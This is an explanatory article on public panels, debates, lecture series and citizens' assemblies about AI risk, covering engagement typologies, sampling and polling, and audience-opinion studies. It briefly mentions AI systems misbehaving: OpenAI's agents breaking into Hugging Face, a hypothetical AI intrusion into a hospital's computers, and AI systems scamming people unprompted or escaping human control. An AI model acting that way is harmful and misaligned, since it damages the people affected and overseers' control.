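# Public panels, debates and citizens' assemblies on AI risk: how they work and what they can show

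## What are the ways of involving the public in questions of AI risk?

Public engagement on AI risk covers events and procedures in which people who neither build nor regulate artificial intelligence hear about its dangers, discuss them, and tell someone with authority what they think. The dangers range from lost jobs and AI-assisted fraud to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. Universities, libraries, charities, campaign groups, companies and parliaments organise such events. An evening lecture for two hundred ticket-holders and a meeting of randomly chosen citizens that lasts several days both count as public engagement, but they provide very different evidence about what the public thinks.

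### The formats

The simplest format is the lecture, in which one speaker addresses an audience and usually takes questions at the end. A panel has several invited speakers and usually a moderator. In a two-sided debate, speakers argue for and against a motion (for example, that governments should halt the training of more powerful AI systems), and the audience often votes before and after. An event series is a set of lectures, panels or discussions that an organiser plans together. At a town hall, officials or company representatives meet with residents, whose questions and complaints take up much of the time.

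The best-known kind of small discussion group is the study circle, common in Sweden and the United States. *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) describes it as 5 to 20 people who meet at least three times, with a volunteer leader, to discuss an issue or work through a set of books. An open consultation is a call for comments that anyone may answer, usually in writing. In an online dialogue, participants exchange views, sometimes by voting on one another's statements.

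The remaining formats depend on sortition, the choice of participants by lottery, which organisers usually adjust so that the group resembles the population. A minipublic is a group chosen this way that learns about an issue, discusses it and gives its view. A citizens' jury is a small minipublic, typically of 12 to 25 people, that answers a defined question. A citizens' assembly typically has 40 to 150 members, meets over several days and writes recommendations. A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample before and after its members read briefings, talk in small groups and question experts, so it mainly produces two sets of survey results rather than an agreed text. These formats were used on other subjects before AI. According to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, the OECD, an intergovernmental group of mostly rich countries, counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies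 by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to abortion.

### Who talks to whom, and who is in the room

These formats can be sorted fairly well by which way information flows and how people come to take part. Rowe and Frewer's typology is based on the direction of flow. In what they call communication, information passes from the sponsor to the public. In consultation, it passes from the public to the sponsor without dialogue, and the sponsor takes it to represent opinions that people already hold. In participation, it passes both ways, and the exchange can change minds on either side.

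| Format | Flow of information | How people come to take part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lecture | To the public | Self-selection |
| Panel | To the public, with some questions back | Self-selection |
| Two-sided debate | To the public; an audience vote returns a little | Self-selection |
| Town hall | Mostly to the public, with comments back | Self-selection |
| Small discussion group | Among participants; to a sponsor if someone reports the talk | Usually self-selection |
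| Open consultation | From the public | Self-selection |
| Online dialogue | From the public or both ways, depending on design | Usually self-selection, sometimes lottery |
| Citizens' jury | Both ways | Lottery |
| Citizens' assembly | Both ways | Lottery |
| Deliberative poll | Both ways | Lottery |

Rowe and Frewer class a public meeting with questions from the floor as communication, because the sponsor has made no provision for using what the audience says, beyond perhaps writing it down. The same reasoning applies to a panel with half an hour of questions, even though it looks like a two-way exchange. Rowe and Frewer attribute part of the bad reputation of public meetings to people mistaking them for participation. The traditional New England town meeting does count as participation, because residents debate and then vote, even though the people who attend are self-selected.

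Citizens' juries and deliberative polls also differ in how they combine opinions, which the table doesn't show. A jury reaches its view through discussion, with no fixed rule for combining opinions, and a dogmatic member can sway the others. A deliberative poll collects a questionnaire from each participant, so quiet people count as much as loud ones. Groups also tend to settle on the first answer that nobody much objects to, and facilitators help counter this.

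An older typology, Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), ranks participation by who holds the power. It draws on American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes to set out eight rungs. Arnstein classes the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as nonparticipation. Informing, consultation and placation are degrees of tokenism, and only partnership, delegated power and citizen control amount to citizen power. On this ladder, a panel counts as informing and an open consultation as consultation. A citizens' assembly whose advice the government may reject reaches at most the fifth rung, placation, where citizens advise and the powerholders decide. Assemblies score well in the table above, so their ranking depends heavily on the criteria used.

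Dean (2017), in *Beyond radicalism and resignation*, observes that most typologies either rank forms of participation from most to least legitimate or sort them by design features. Arnstein's ladder is the first kind, and Rowe and Frewer's typology is the second. The ladder helps expose meetings held for show, but it assumes that more power for citizens is better, which is disputed when the subject is a technical risk. Arnstein conceded that the ladder was a simplification and that a real one might have 150 rungs. Rowe and Frewer hold that no format is fair or unfair in itself, because a sponsor can spoil a citizens' jury by slanting the information or ignoring the result.

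Researchers have applied the ladder to AI companies. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed twelve people, nine of them practitioners in commercial AI labs, between September 2022 and January 2023. Citizens' juries, surveys and requests for comment all came up as possible methods. The labs' actual efforts were piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions. The sample is small and the interviews date from the start of the chatbot boom, so the study is weak evidence of what companies do now.

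### Self-selection, lotteries and control groups

Self-selection means that participants choose to take part and therefore differ from those who stay away. If 80% of the audience at a panel on extinction raise their hands when the moderator asks who is worried, the organiser learns something about people who attend such panels, but almost nothing about the city's other residents. Having more participants does not solve the problem, since ten thousand comments on an open consultation can be as unrepresentative as a hundred.

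Letting anyone take part can also distort polls. For this reason, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves out every survey that relied on online panels anyone can join. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. Careless or joking answers may explain part of that gap, but they are also a risk of open recruitment.

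Sortition, or selection by lottery, reduces the problem but does not remove it. People chosen by lottery may still decline, and organisers can balance the group by age, sex or education but not by a trait they never measured, such as willingness to spend a weekend talking about AI. Small groups also have large sampling errors. For a simple random sample of *n* people who split evenly on a question, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or roughly 10 percentage points for an assembly of 100 and 25 for a jury of 16. Even with a perfect lottery, a jury's vote is a poor estimate of national opinion, and the reasons jurors give may be more informative than the vote count.

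A control group is made up of comparable people who answer the same surveys without taking part in the event, and it helps researchers estimate how much of a change in opinion the event caused. Suppose 40% of participants favour stricter rules before a deliberative poll and 55% afterwards, a shift of 15 points, but between the two surveys an AI system breaks into a hospital's computers and the story leads the news for a week. If support in the control group rises from 40% to 48% over the same period, the news probably accounts for about 8 points, and the best estimate of the poll's own effect is 15 − 8 = 7 points. The surest way to make the two groups comparable is to divide one pool of willing people at random. People who declined the invitation make a bad control group, because they may have been less open to changing their minds from the start.

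A study can use random assignment without a representative sample, or the reverse. An organiser who splits a list of ticket-buyers at random can measure how a debate affects ticket-buyers, but not how it would affect anyone else. A citizens' assembly may mirror the country closely, but without a control group nobody can tell how much of any change in its members' views came from the assembly.

### Three kinds of question

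"AI risk" covers questions that call for different kinds of answer. A proposed law might, for example, bar companies from releasing a powerful new AI model until independent testers have passed it.

Part of the argument about such a law is about facts and predictions: how likely an untested model is to escape human control, how many dangerous models the tests would catch, how long the tests would take, and whether Chinese developers would pull ahead in the meantime. These questions have right answers, even if nobody can yet give them with confidence.

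People who agree on the forecasts can still disagree about what to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone agrees testing would delay each AI model by a year, hold up some medical discoveries, and cut the chance of human extinction from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. With about eight billion people alive, that reduction is equivalent to saving eight million lives on average, and someone who reasons this way will conclude that the delay is worth it. Someone else may refuse to let patients go without treatment, which is a certain harm, in order to reduce a small probability. A third person may object that the company's investors collect the gains while everyone shares the danger. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how much risk a person or society should accept for a given benefit (their risk tolerance) and who should get the benefit.

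The remaining questions are about policy, such as which models the law covers, who pays the testers, and what happens to a company that releases a model anyway. The answers draw on the forecasts, the values, and practical knowledge of how regulators work.

Two panellists who put the same odds on an AI catastrophe may vote differently on a law to regulate AI, while a third who thinks extinction is a fantasy may support the law to stop fraud. A show of hands would not reveal their estimates or their reasons. DemocracyNext argues that the questions of how to govern AI are "not just technical" and that a diverse group of ordinary people should therefore help answer them. This argument is strongest for questions of value, on which a bus driver has the same standing as a computer scientist, and much weaker for the probability of losing control of a model. The two kinds of question cannot be fully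 separated, because an assembly that hears one-sided forecasts will apply its values to the wrong odds.

### Why interest has grown

Opinion polls from autumn 2026 help explain the appetite for such events, but how to read them depends on the kind of question asked. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults carried out in late September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace about right. People may answer "too quickly" because of a forecast, a value or a wish for regulation, and Rowe and Frewer warn that those who tick the same box on a closed question may have quite different reasons.

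Poll results on extinction depend heavily on how the question is worded. In September, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked Americans a question that Roser quotes: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those who answered, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in all. In October, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, which The Pulse of NH carried as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, asked people to rate the risk itself, and 33% called the risk of human extinction from AI high. The two results are compatible, because a person who puts the chance at 5% can be very concerned about it without calling it high.

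Questions about policy drew wider agreement. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported a September survey by CBS News and YouGov in which most respondents wanted AI development to slow down but not stop, and thought the United States had to move faster than China. Those two wishes are in tension, and pollsters have no way of asking respondents to reconcile them in a poll.

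Worry about AI has risen over the years, though not on every measure. Roser notes that in Pew's surveys, Americans more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, according to Semafor's report on a Bentley University and Gallup survey, *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. But 63% already thought in February that AI was advancing too quickly, as Pew Research Center showed in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). By October, loss of control over powerful models had become an increasingly pressing concern, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and leaders of the companies that build them were calling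 for a slowdown.

All these figures are American, and attitudes differ elsewhere. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tend to be more fearful about the future. Worry alone does not bring people to a lecture or a citizens' assembly. Distrust of the usual channels probably matters as much. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% said neither main party could be trusted to handle AI well, and in the Bentley-Gallup survey, only 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly.

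## How are public panels, debates and lecture series on AI risk organised?

Organisers face much the same choices whether the event is a library discussion for twelve people or a three-night lecture series in a theatre. Someone has to convene the event and pay for it. The organiser picks a question, invites speakers, finds a moderator, recruits an audience, divides the time, and decides how much the audience may say and what to do with the recording. Nearly all of this happens before the event begins, and it largely determines which views the audience will hear.

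### Convenors and funders

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, founded the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that year with the Global Risk Institute, a non-profit that studies risk for banks, insurers and pension managers. The AI Safety Foundation, a Canadian charity that Hinton also co-founded, was a partner. Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, gave the first edition, Global Risk Institute's *AI RISING: Risk vs Reward*. According to Rickwood's *AI Risks and Rewards in the Hinton Lecture Spotlight* (2024), Steinhardt put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% and the chance of immense economic value and radical prosperity at 50%.

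By 2025 the AI Safety Foundation, a charity, was in charge of the Hinton Lectures. In *The Hinton Lectures™ Return* (2025), it promised to explore the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The three evenings of November 2026 dealt with alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), the control of AI that improves itself, and governance. The titles no longer included the word "reward", which fits the foundation's stated aim of increasing awareness and scientific understanding of AI's catastrophic risks. A listener who wanted the dangers weighed against the benefits would probably have got more from the first edition.

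Companies help fund the lectures, and some of their employees speak at them. Manulife, a Toronto insurer and financial group, became presenting sponsor in 2025, and Manulife (2026) announced a partnership covering the 2026 and 2027 lectures. The telecoms company TELUS was "evening sponsor". The programme in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists two panellists beside the lecturer each night. One of the first night's panellists came from the Global Risk Institute, and both of the second night's came from sponsors: Jodie Wallis, Manulife's chief AI officer, and Jesslyn Dymond, who works on responsible data and AI at TELUS. There is no sign that the sponsors shaped the lectures, and it is hard to see what an insurer gains commercially from a lecturer who warns of an AI takeover within three years. But when sponsors fill both panel seats, there is no room on the panel for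 a researcher who thinks the lecturer is wrong.

A university that pays for its own panel still has interests. Penn AI, the University of Pennsylvania's AI programme, convened and sponsored *The Many Dimensions of AI Risk* in October 2026. Its speakers included the vice provost who oversees the university's $1.4 billion research enterprise and the business school's vice dean for AI.

Organisers outside the AI safety movement tend to define risk in terms of their own field. In 2026, a branch of the Institute of Public Administration of Canada ran three sessions in Ottawa on ethics, citizens' experience and changes to the workforce (IPAC-NCR, *The Power of AI in Public Service*). At Nrth, a technology festival in Toronto, the audience heard about risk from people with a product to sell. The finance chief of the AI developer Cohere and an executive of the bank TD discussed responsible adoption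 of AI and their firms' new partnership, according to BetaKit's *Nrth Festival’s inaugural opening night was a prompt to bring human control* (2026). The Institute of Physics, a learned society, came closer to the Toronto lectures with a London event in May 2026 on the question "Are We in Control?" It advertised three perspectives on advanced AI: safety, human influence on how systems behave, and the fallibility that human and machine judgement share.

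Public bodies sometimes host speakers who give the most serious warnings about AI. In January 2026, the city government of Hobart, Tasmania, held a one-hour lecture by Hinton in its town hall and streamed it on its YouTube channel.

### The question

The Hobart lecture was titled *Will Artificial Intelligence take over?*, a question listeners could answer with no. Three weeks later Hinton spoke on much the same subject at Queen's University in Ontario, under the title *Living with Alien Beings*, subtitled "How we can coexist with superintelligent AI". Accepting the Ontario title means accepting that AI far more capable than people is coming, which leaves only the terms of coexistence to discuss.

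Organisers can also narrow a question in the other direction. In a published lecture from April 2026, a speaker at Gresham College (2026) in London compared AI with fire. After the Great Fire of 1666, Londoners redesigned the city around fire rather than give it up, and the speaker concluded that the question for AI is how to build and use it safely, not whether to stop it. Some campaigners want to discuss whether to stop, but the comparison excludes that question in the opening minutes.

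Many programmes mix open and loaded questions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, advertised a "town hall" at Georgetown University in November 2026 titled *AI and The Future of Law, Health, Society, and Democracy*. One open question was whether AI developers' worries are "overstated or timely warnings". A loaded one was who benefits from AI in health and who is "harmed and left behind", which assumes that some people are harmed.

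A two-sided debate gives the organiser less freedom, because the motion has to give both sides a position they can defend. In the 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto, two speakers argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat and two argued that it does not. A milder motion, such as "AI needs sensible rules", would have given the opposition almost nothing to argue.

### Speakers and moderators

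A committee picks the Hinton lecturer. In 2024 its members were Hinton, Beth Barnes, Roger Grosse, Shane Legg and Jade Leung (Global Risk Institute, 2024), and all but Leung appear on the foundation's 2026 list. Barnes runs METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Legg co-founded Google DeepMind. The committee has chosen Steinhardt, then Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI, then Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, all of whom work on making AI safe. The members are well placed to recognise good research in that field, but they are presumably much less likely to invite somebody who thinks the field's central worry is unfounded.

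Speakers who disagree may not do so in front of the audience. Hinton and Steinhardt seemed "very aligned" on stage on the first evening in 2024, according to Global News' *Why the ‘godfather of AI’ says Industrial Revolution-style job changes loom* (2024), but at dinner afterwards with a reporter and about a dozen guests, Hinton said that they "agree to disagree". Hinton calls himself a worried pessimist and Steinhardt a worried optimist. Discussing that difference might have been more useful to the audience than discussing the points on which they agreed, but nobody on stage had the job of raising it.

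Choosing speakers from different kinds of employer does not guarantee an argument either. In September 2026 the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard institute that studies the internet and society, brought together Jeff Dunn of the Digital Trust Council, Amit Goldenberg of Harvard Business School and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The center's director, Alex Pascal, opened with the question "What do we want from AI?" According to the Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?*, the panel spent much of its time on how to test AI systems. Ghosh argued against letting a short list of approved organisations do all the evaluating and wanted the public to be able to report faults. Dunn said that a test nobody audits is "just a marketing stunt". A general audience could follow these concrete policy points, but the opening question was not about how likely a catastrophe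 is, and nobody in the Gazette's account argued about it.

Another difficulty with this mixture is that the people who know most about an incident or a company often can't talk about it. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and Ghosh said he couldn't comment on the break-in. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reported that Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, did not discuss particular companies' decisions at a press session before his lectures. An organiser can at least tell the audience about such ties. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), the Hinton Lectures' website gave the date Christiano joined the OpenAI board.

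Moderators usually come from outside the field. In Toronto, the journalist Farah Nasser moderated in 2025 and the futurist Sínead Bovell in 2026. An outsider can ask what a term means and press a speaker who avoids a question, but will rarely know enough to challenge a forecast. At a lecture with no opposing speaker, the forecast may go unchallenged.

### Filling the seats

The Global Risk Institute hired an advertising agency, FUSE Create, for the first Hinton Lectures, with a campaign that aimed to bring 2,400 people to the theatre over two evenings. LBBOnline, a trade publication, reported that the event was full within two weeks of its launch. The 2,400 figure counts places, and anyone who booked both evenings took two. Some people who book also don't turn up, so probably well under 2,400 individuals attended.

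Publicity for a lecture series can look like journalism. Before the 2025 edition, the technology news site BetaKit ran an article, *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*, that quoted Evans at length and looked like a news feature, but a line at the end identified it as "presented by" the AI Safety Foundation. The foundation is also a partner in a $10,000 prize for journalism on AI safety. The first shortlist, in the Canadian Journalism Foundation's *CJF names shortlist for inaugural CJF-Hinton Award* (2026), consisted of work on sexual deepfakes and climate disinformation, with nothing on human extinction, so it gives little support to the worry that such a prize rewards alarm.

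Price and timing also affect who attends. Self-selection is unavoidable at events like these, but organisers often add to it unintentionally. The Ottawa series for public administrators cost members $10 a session and non-members $25, or $20 and $50 for all three. The Council of Canadians, a campaign group, set five prices for its *Civil Society Summit on the AI Industry* in Montreal, from $180 for professionals down to nothing for people "deeply engaged in AI-related activism" who could not afford a ticket. This made the summit more affordable, but it also reserved the free seats for activists. Penn AI held its panel from 10:00 to 11:30 on a Wednesday morning, when most people with ordinary jobs are at work.

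Live events reach few people compared with online video. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but one video that it paid an established creator to make with it got 1.6 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The creator's video got more than 600 times as many views as there were places at the first Hinton Lectures. However, a view may last under a minute, and a person watching a video at home can't ask the speaker a question.

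### Time and the audience's part in it

Each of the three evenings of the 2026 Hinton Lectures ran from 6:00 to 7:30, with a lecture followed by a moderated conversation. The programme lists audience questions only once, in a "brief" session at the end of the third night, so ticket-holders mostly listened. This format suits a long argument with several steps, which is hard to follow if people keep interrupting, but the organisers learn little about what the audience thought.

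The public library in Mililani, Hawaii, divided the time differently at its October 2026 session, *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*. The session lasted 60 to 90 minutes and had room for twelve adults, who had to register but needed no knowledge of AI. They were to watch a talk by Tristan Harris, of the Center for Humane Technology, and then discuss it with a facilitator. If the video takes 20 minutes of a 90-minute session, twelve people who share the remaining 70 have almost six minutes each. In a theatre of 1,200, ten minutes of questions might let five people speak, or one in 240. But a library would need 200 such sessions to offer as many places as the first Hinton Lectures.

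Few branch libraries have an AI specialist. The AI Safety & Awareness Project, an education group that partnered with the Mililani library, helps to fill the gap. It belongs to AI Safety Conversations, a coalition of libraries and AI safety organisations. WebJunction's *Intentional AI conversations at your library* (2026) describes the scheme, which the project's director of partnerships, Andres Ramirez, presented at a webinar for librarians in September. A library gets a ready-made discussion, free materials, weekly office hours and regular calls with other branches. The further reading offered with the webinar expressed a good deal of worry about AI and not much doubt about those worries. It included a report on the Hugging Face break-in, another on a researcher who quit Anthropic over fears about AI, and a blog that often covers AI risk.

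The group's slides, which WebJunction offers to librarians, also contain a forecasting exercise. The audience guesses whether an AI system will, before 2030, scam someone without explicit instructions to do so. The presenter then reveals the 99% estimate from a prediction market, which combines people's guesses about future events into one number. The Hawaii Department of Labor's *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going* (2026), a deck on a state government website, contains the same exercise. Asking people to commit to a number before they hear the experts' number is good teaching. The choice of question is weaker, because a near-certain answer gives people no practice in judging uncertain things and leaves them with the impression that the alarming answer is the right one. Adding a second question with an answer near 30% would fix that.

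### Recordings and what follows

A recording lets people who weren't there check what a speaker said. The AI Safety Foundation keeps the 2026 lectures online, and Evans has put the slides and videos of his 2025 lectures on his own site, under *Hinton Lectures 2025*. Other people can also republish a recording with their own framing, which the organiser may not control. Within weeks of the 2026 lectures, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, republished them with his own introduction. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he begged listeners who found Christiano persuasive to "get off the sidelines", ideally by taking a full-time job on the problem. Podcast listeners therefore heard an appeal for recruits before the lecture, which ticket-holders had heard without it.

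The page where the foundation streamed the opening lecture, *AI alignment*, has a donation link beneath the video. According to Infobae, the news site Gizmodo commented on the lectures that some AI safety organisations raise funds and that urgency helps them do so, though it thought it cynical to look no further than that. Theatres and museums also ask for donations, but the foundation's income may depend on how frightened the viewer is.

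### Informing and mobilising

An organiser who wants to inform an audience succeeds if people leave understanding the dispute better, whatever they conclude, while one who wants to mobilise them needs them to do something afterwards. The two aims overlap because people usually need some facts before they act. The clearest way to tell them apart is to look at what the organiser measures.

Humans in Control is an American campaign that Vael Gates founded in January 2026. In a grant application for a student programme, it proposes to measure success by the number of active volunteers, trained leaders, chapters and elected representatives "contacted and moved". It asks for at least $25,000 to start four or more campus chapters, including $10,000 for small grants to the chapters and $8,000 for training and gatherings. With $75,000, it would aim for about ten chapters. Both budgets work out at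 roughly $6,000 to $7,500 per chapter. The student leaders would be unpaid, and existing staff would supervise them at no extra charge.

On 14 November 2026, volunteers for the campaign Humans in Control held "AI Reality Check" presentations across the United States, including a free one at the public library in Issaquah, near Seattle. The listing for *AI Reality Check* advertised a short talk in plain language, "real audience participation" and "practical ways to take action". Humans in Control called the date a "day of action" in its announcement to supporters. The campaign has a charitable arm for public education and another arm for work on election candidates, and it hopes to make AI an issue in the 2028 presidential race. It takes donations from employees of the leading AI companies but refuses them from founders and top executives.

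There is a good case for events like this. Companies spend far more to lobby governments in private, and citizens who want to push back have long held public meetings. Humans in Control argues that an organised public is one of the forces that move governments. An audience that knows who the host is can allow for the host's bias, as it would at a party rally. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group critical of the AI industry, was open about its purpose when it held a day-long Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) reported that Democrats and Republicans filled an auditorium for the event, which was about pushing for regulation.

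An open purpose doesn't make the guest list neutral. In January the same institute had gathered about 90 political and community leaders in New Orleans to discuss AI. It deliberately left out the industry because, one of its directors said, corporate influence had dominated earlier meetings. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* describes the resulting declaration, which drew support from trade unions and conservative broadcasters. That support is striking evidence of agreement between left and right, but it doesn't show that the declaration would hold up against objections from the people who build AI, because none of them attended.

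Critics have a stronger complaint about events whose names promise a more open discussion than the audience gets. The Mililani library called its session a "community conversation", but it started from one campaigner's video. "Reality check" implies that the facts are settled and the audience has yet to learn them. Humans in Control also acknowledges in its announcement that people may care about present harms such as job losses without wanting to organise around loss of control, and that its programmes therefore connect the two. Its long-term aim is an international agreement under which nobody may develop superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it, but the public listing refers to "commonsense steps". Someone who came because they were worried about a child's homework could fairly feel that the invitation had left out the group's main aim.

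The word "grassroots" attracts the same suspicion. In *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, accused a different group, Humans First, of being a front for wealthy donors. The article is openly hostile and calls the group a "censorship vehicle", so it is a poor guide to anyone's motives. Still, it matters to an audience whether neighbours or a national office organised the event. Humans in Control tells its supporters that paid staff recruit and train volunteers, who then lead their own teams, but people who see only the listing for a library talk don't get that explanation.

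The campaign's defenders can reply that every movement begins with what people already care about, and that a group called Humans in Control is open about its concern. Both listings also name the organisations involved, so readers can look them up. That is enough for a rally, but a library needs to do more because people trust it to be neutral. It can easily tell participants beforehand who supplied the materials and what that group wants, and follow Harris's video with a ten-minute talk by someone who thinks Harris is wrong.

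## Do panels and debates change what audiences believe?

Adding a speaker who disagrees would make a library session on AI risk fairer, and it might also change the direction in which the audience's opinion shifts. At Harvard University in March 2026, an audience heard one author argue that AI could wipe out humanity, while a moderator raised objections, and the audience's estimates of the danger rose. In Toronto in 2023, an audience heard two speakers on each side, and support for the view that AI is an existential threat fell slightly. Most people at both events seem to have kept the opinion they arrived with. Nobody appears to have checked months later whether those who changed their minds still held their new opinion.

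### A book talk at Harvard

The speaker at Harvard was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about artificial superintelligence. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13. Kestin had collected objections beforehand from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One objection was that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from human writing and may therefore understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

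*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of one event's audience. People scanned a code and answered the same questions anonymously before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies go largely unimpeded by outside intervention. Respondents picked one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Of about 180 people who attended, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across the two surveys.

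Of those 89, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. With each answer counted as the midpoint of its range, the mean estimate rose 6.4 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean is a better guide to how far the audience moved. The median is the answer of the middle person, the 45th of 89, and because the ranges are so wide, it can jump by 20 points when only a few people change range.

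How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean shift in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

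The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing. Before the talk, familiarity had no clear relation to people's estimates. Afterwards, people who had known less tended to give higher estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with objections such as the one about language models. That may be right, but only two experts changed their estimates, both downward. If each was equally likely to move up or down, both would move down a quarter of the time. The experts also classified themselves as experts, and did so after the talk.

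People's mean confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who felt very or completely confident went from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most, by 0.8 of a point, among people with only a little prior familiarity. Those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. Another possible explanation is that an hour with a fluent speaker makes newcomers feel they have understood a subject. The survey didn't test what people had learned, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

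### How much of the shift to believe

The audience at an event with that title was clearly self-selected. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Kestin and Soares use for comparison, a nearly identical question got a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The Harvard audience started at three times that mean. It isn't representative of the public, or even of Harvard. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of the university's undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

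A separate problem is that 40 people answered before the event but not after it. Some may have left for unrelated reasons, but others may have left because they were unimpressed. If none of the 40 changed their estimate, the total rise of about 570 points among the 89 matched people (89 × 6.4) averages 4.4 points across all 129. (Using the rounded group shifts in the table, the average falls from 6.1 to 4.2.) To cancel the effect, the 40 would have had to lower their estimates by an average of 14 points, which is implausible for people who heard the same talk. The true shift in the room was therefore probably smaller than 6.4 points but still upward.

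There was no control group. That matters less here than in a study lasting weeks, since only about an hour passed between the two surveys and no news story can explain the change. But a control group would have shown whether people change their answers simply because they are asked the same question twice while thinking about AI risk. That effect may be real. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a set of informal polls by a group that studies the future of AI, included a dummy among its arguments that AI threatens humanity, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling of eleven, and overall they reacted to it much as they did to the real arguments.

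Social pressure could also have raised the numbers. People answered the second survey just after listening to a man who had told them that everyone might die, and they could guess which answers he hoped for. Anonymity reduces this pressure but, as Kestin and Soares concede, doesn't remove it.

The phrase about companies going "largely unimpeded" appeared in both surveys, so it can't have produced the shift. But it means that the answers estimate the risk if companies go unimpeded, not the overall risk. Someone who puts the risk at 70% if companies go unimpeded and 10% if governments step in, and thinks the two futures equally likely, has an overall estimate of 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. A headline that the Harvard audience thinks humanity has a 70% chance of losing everything would leave out the condition, which Soares wants to change.

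Soares, who co-wrote the paper, also gave the talk and wrote the book under discussion, and Kestin moderated. A finding that an hour with Soares changes minds is useful to Soares, and he and Kestin decided what to emphasise. Nothing suggests that they tampered with anything. They published the breakdown by familiarity, including its unflattering last row, and they list most of the weaknesses above themselves. One result they emphasised is a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which compares the observed split of 29 up and 6 down with an even split. This is good evidence that the movement was not chance, but it doesn't show whether arguments, politeness or repetition caused it.

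### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series run by a charitable foundation, held a debate in Toronto on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against. Each speaker gave a six-minute opening and a short rebuttal, then summed up after about 40 minutes of open discussion. In a vote before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds.

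Few in the audience seem to have been persuaded, even if they were open to it. Several versions of the result were reported, including a six-point loss for Bengio and Tegmark shown on a screen in the hall and a four-point loss that circulated afterwards. The official figure is a three-point loss. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the organiser's results page, gives a swing of −3% and names the opposing team as the winner. A notice that Munk Debates (2023) published six days after the event also gives 3%. Support for the motion therefore ended at about 64%.

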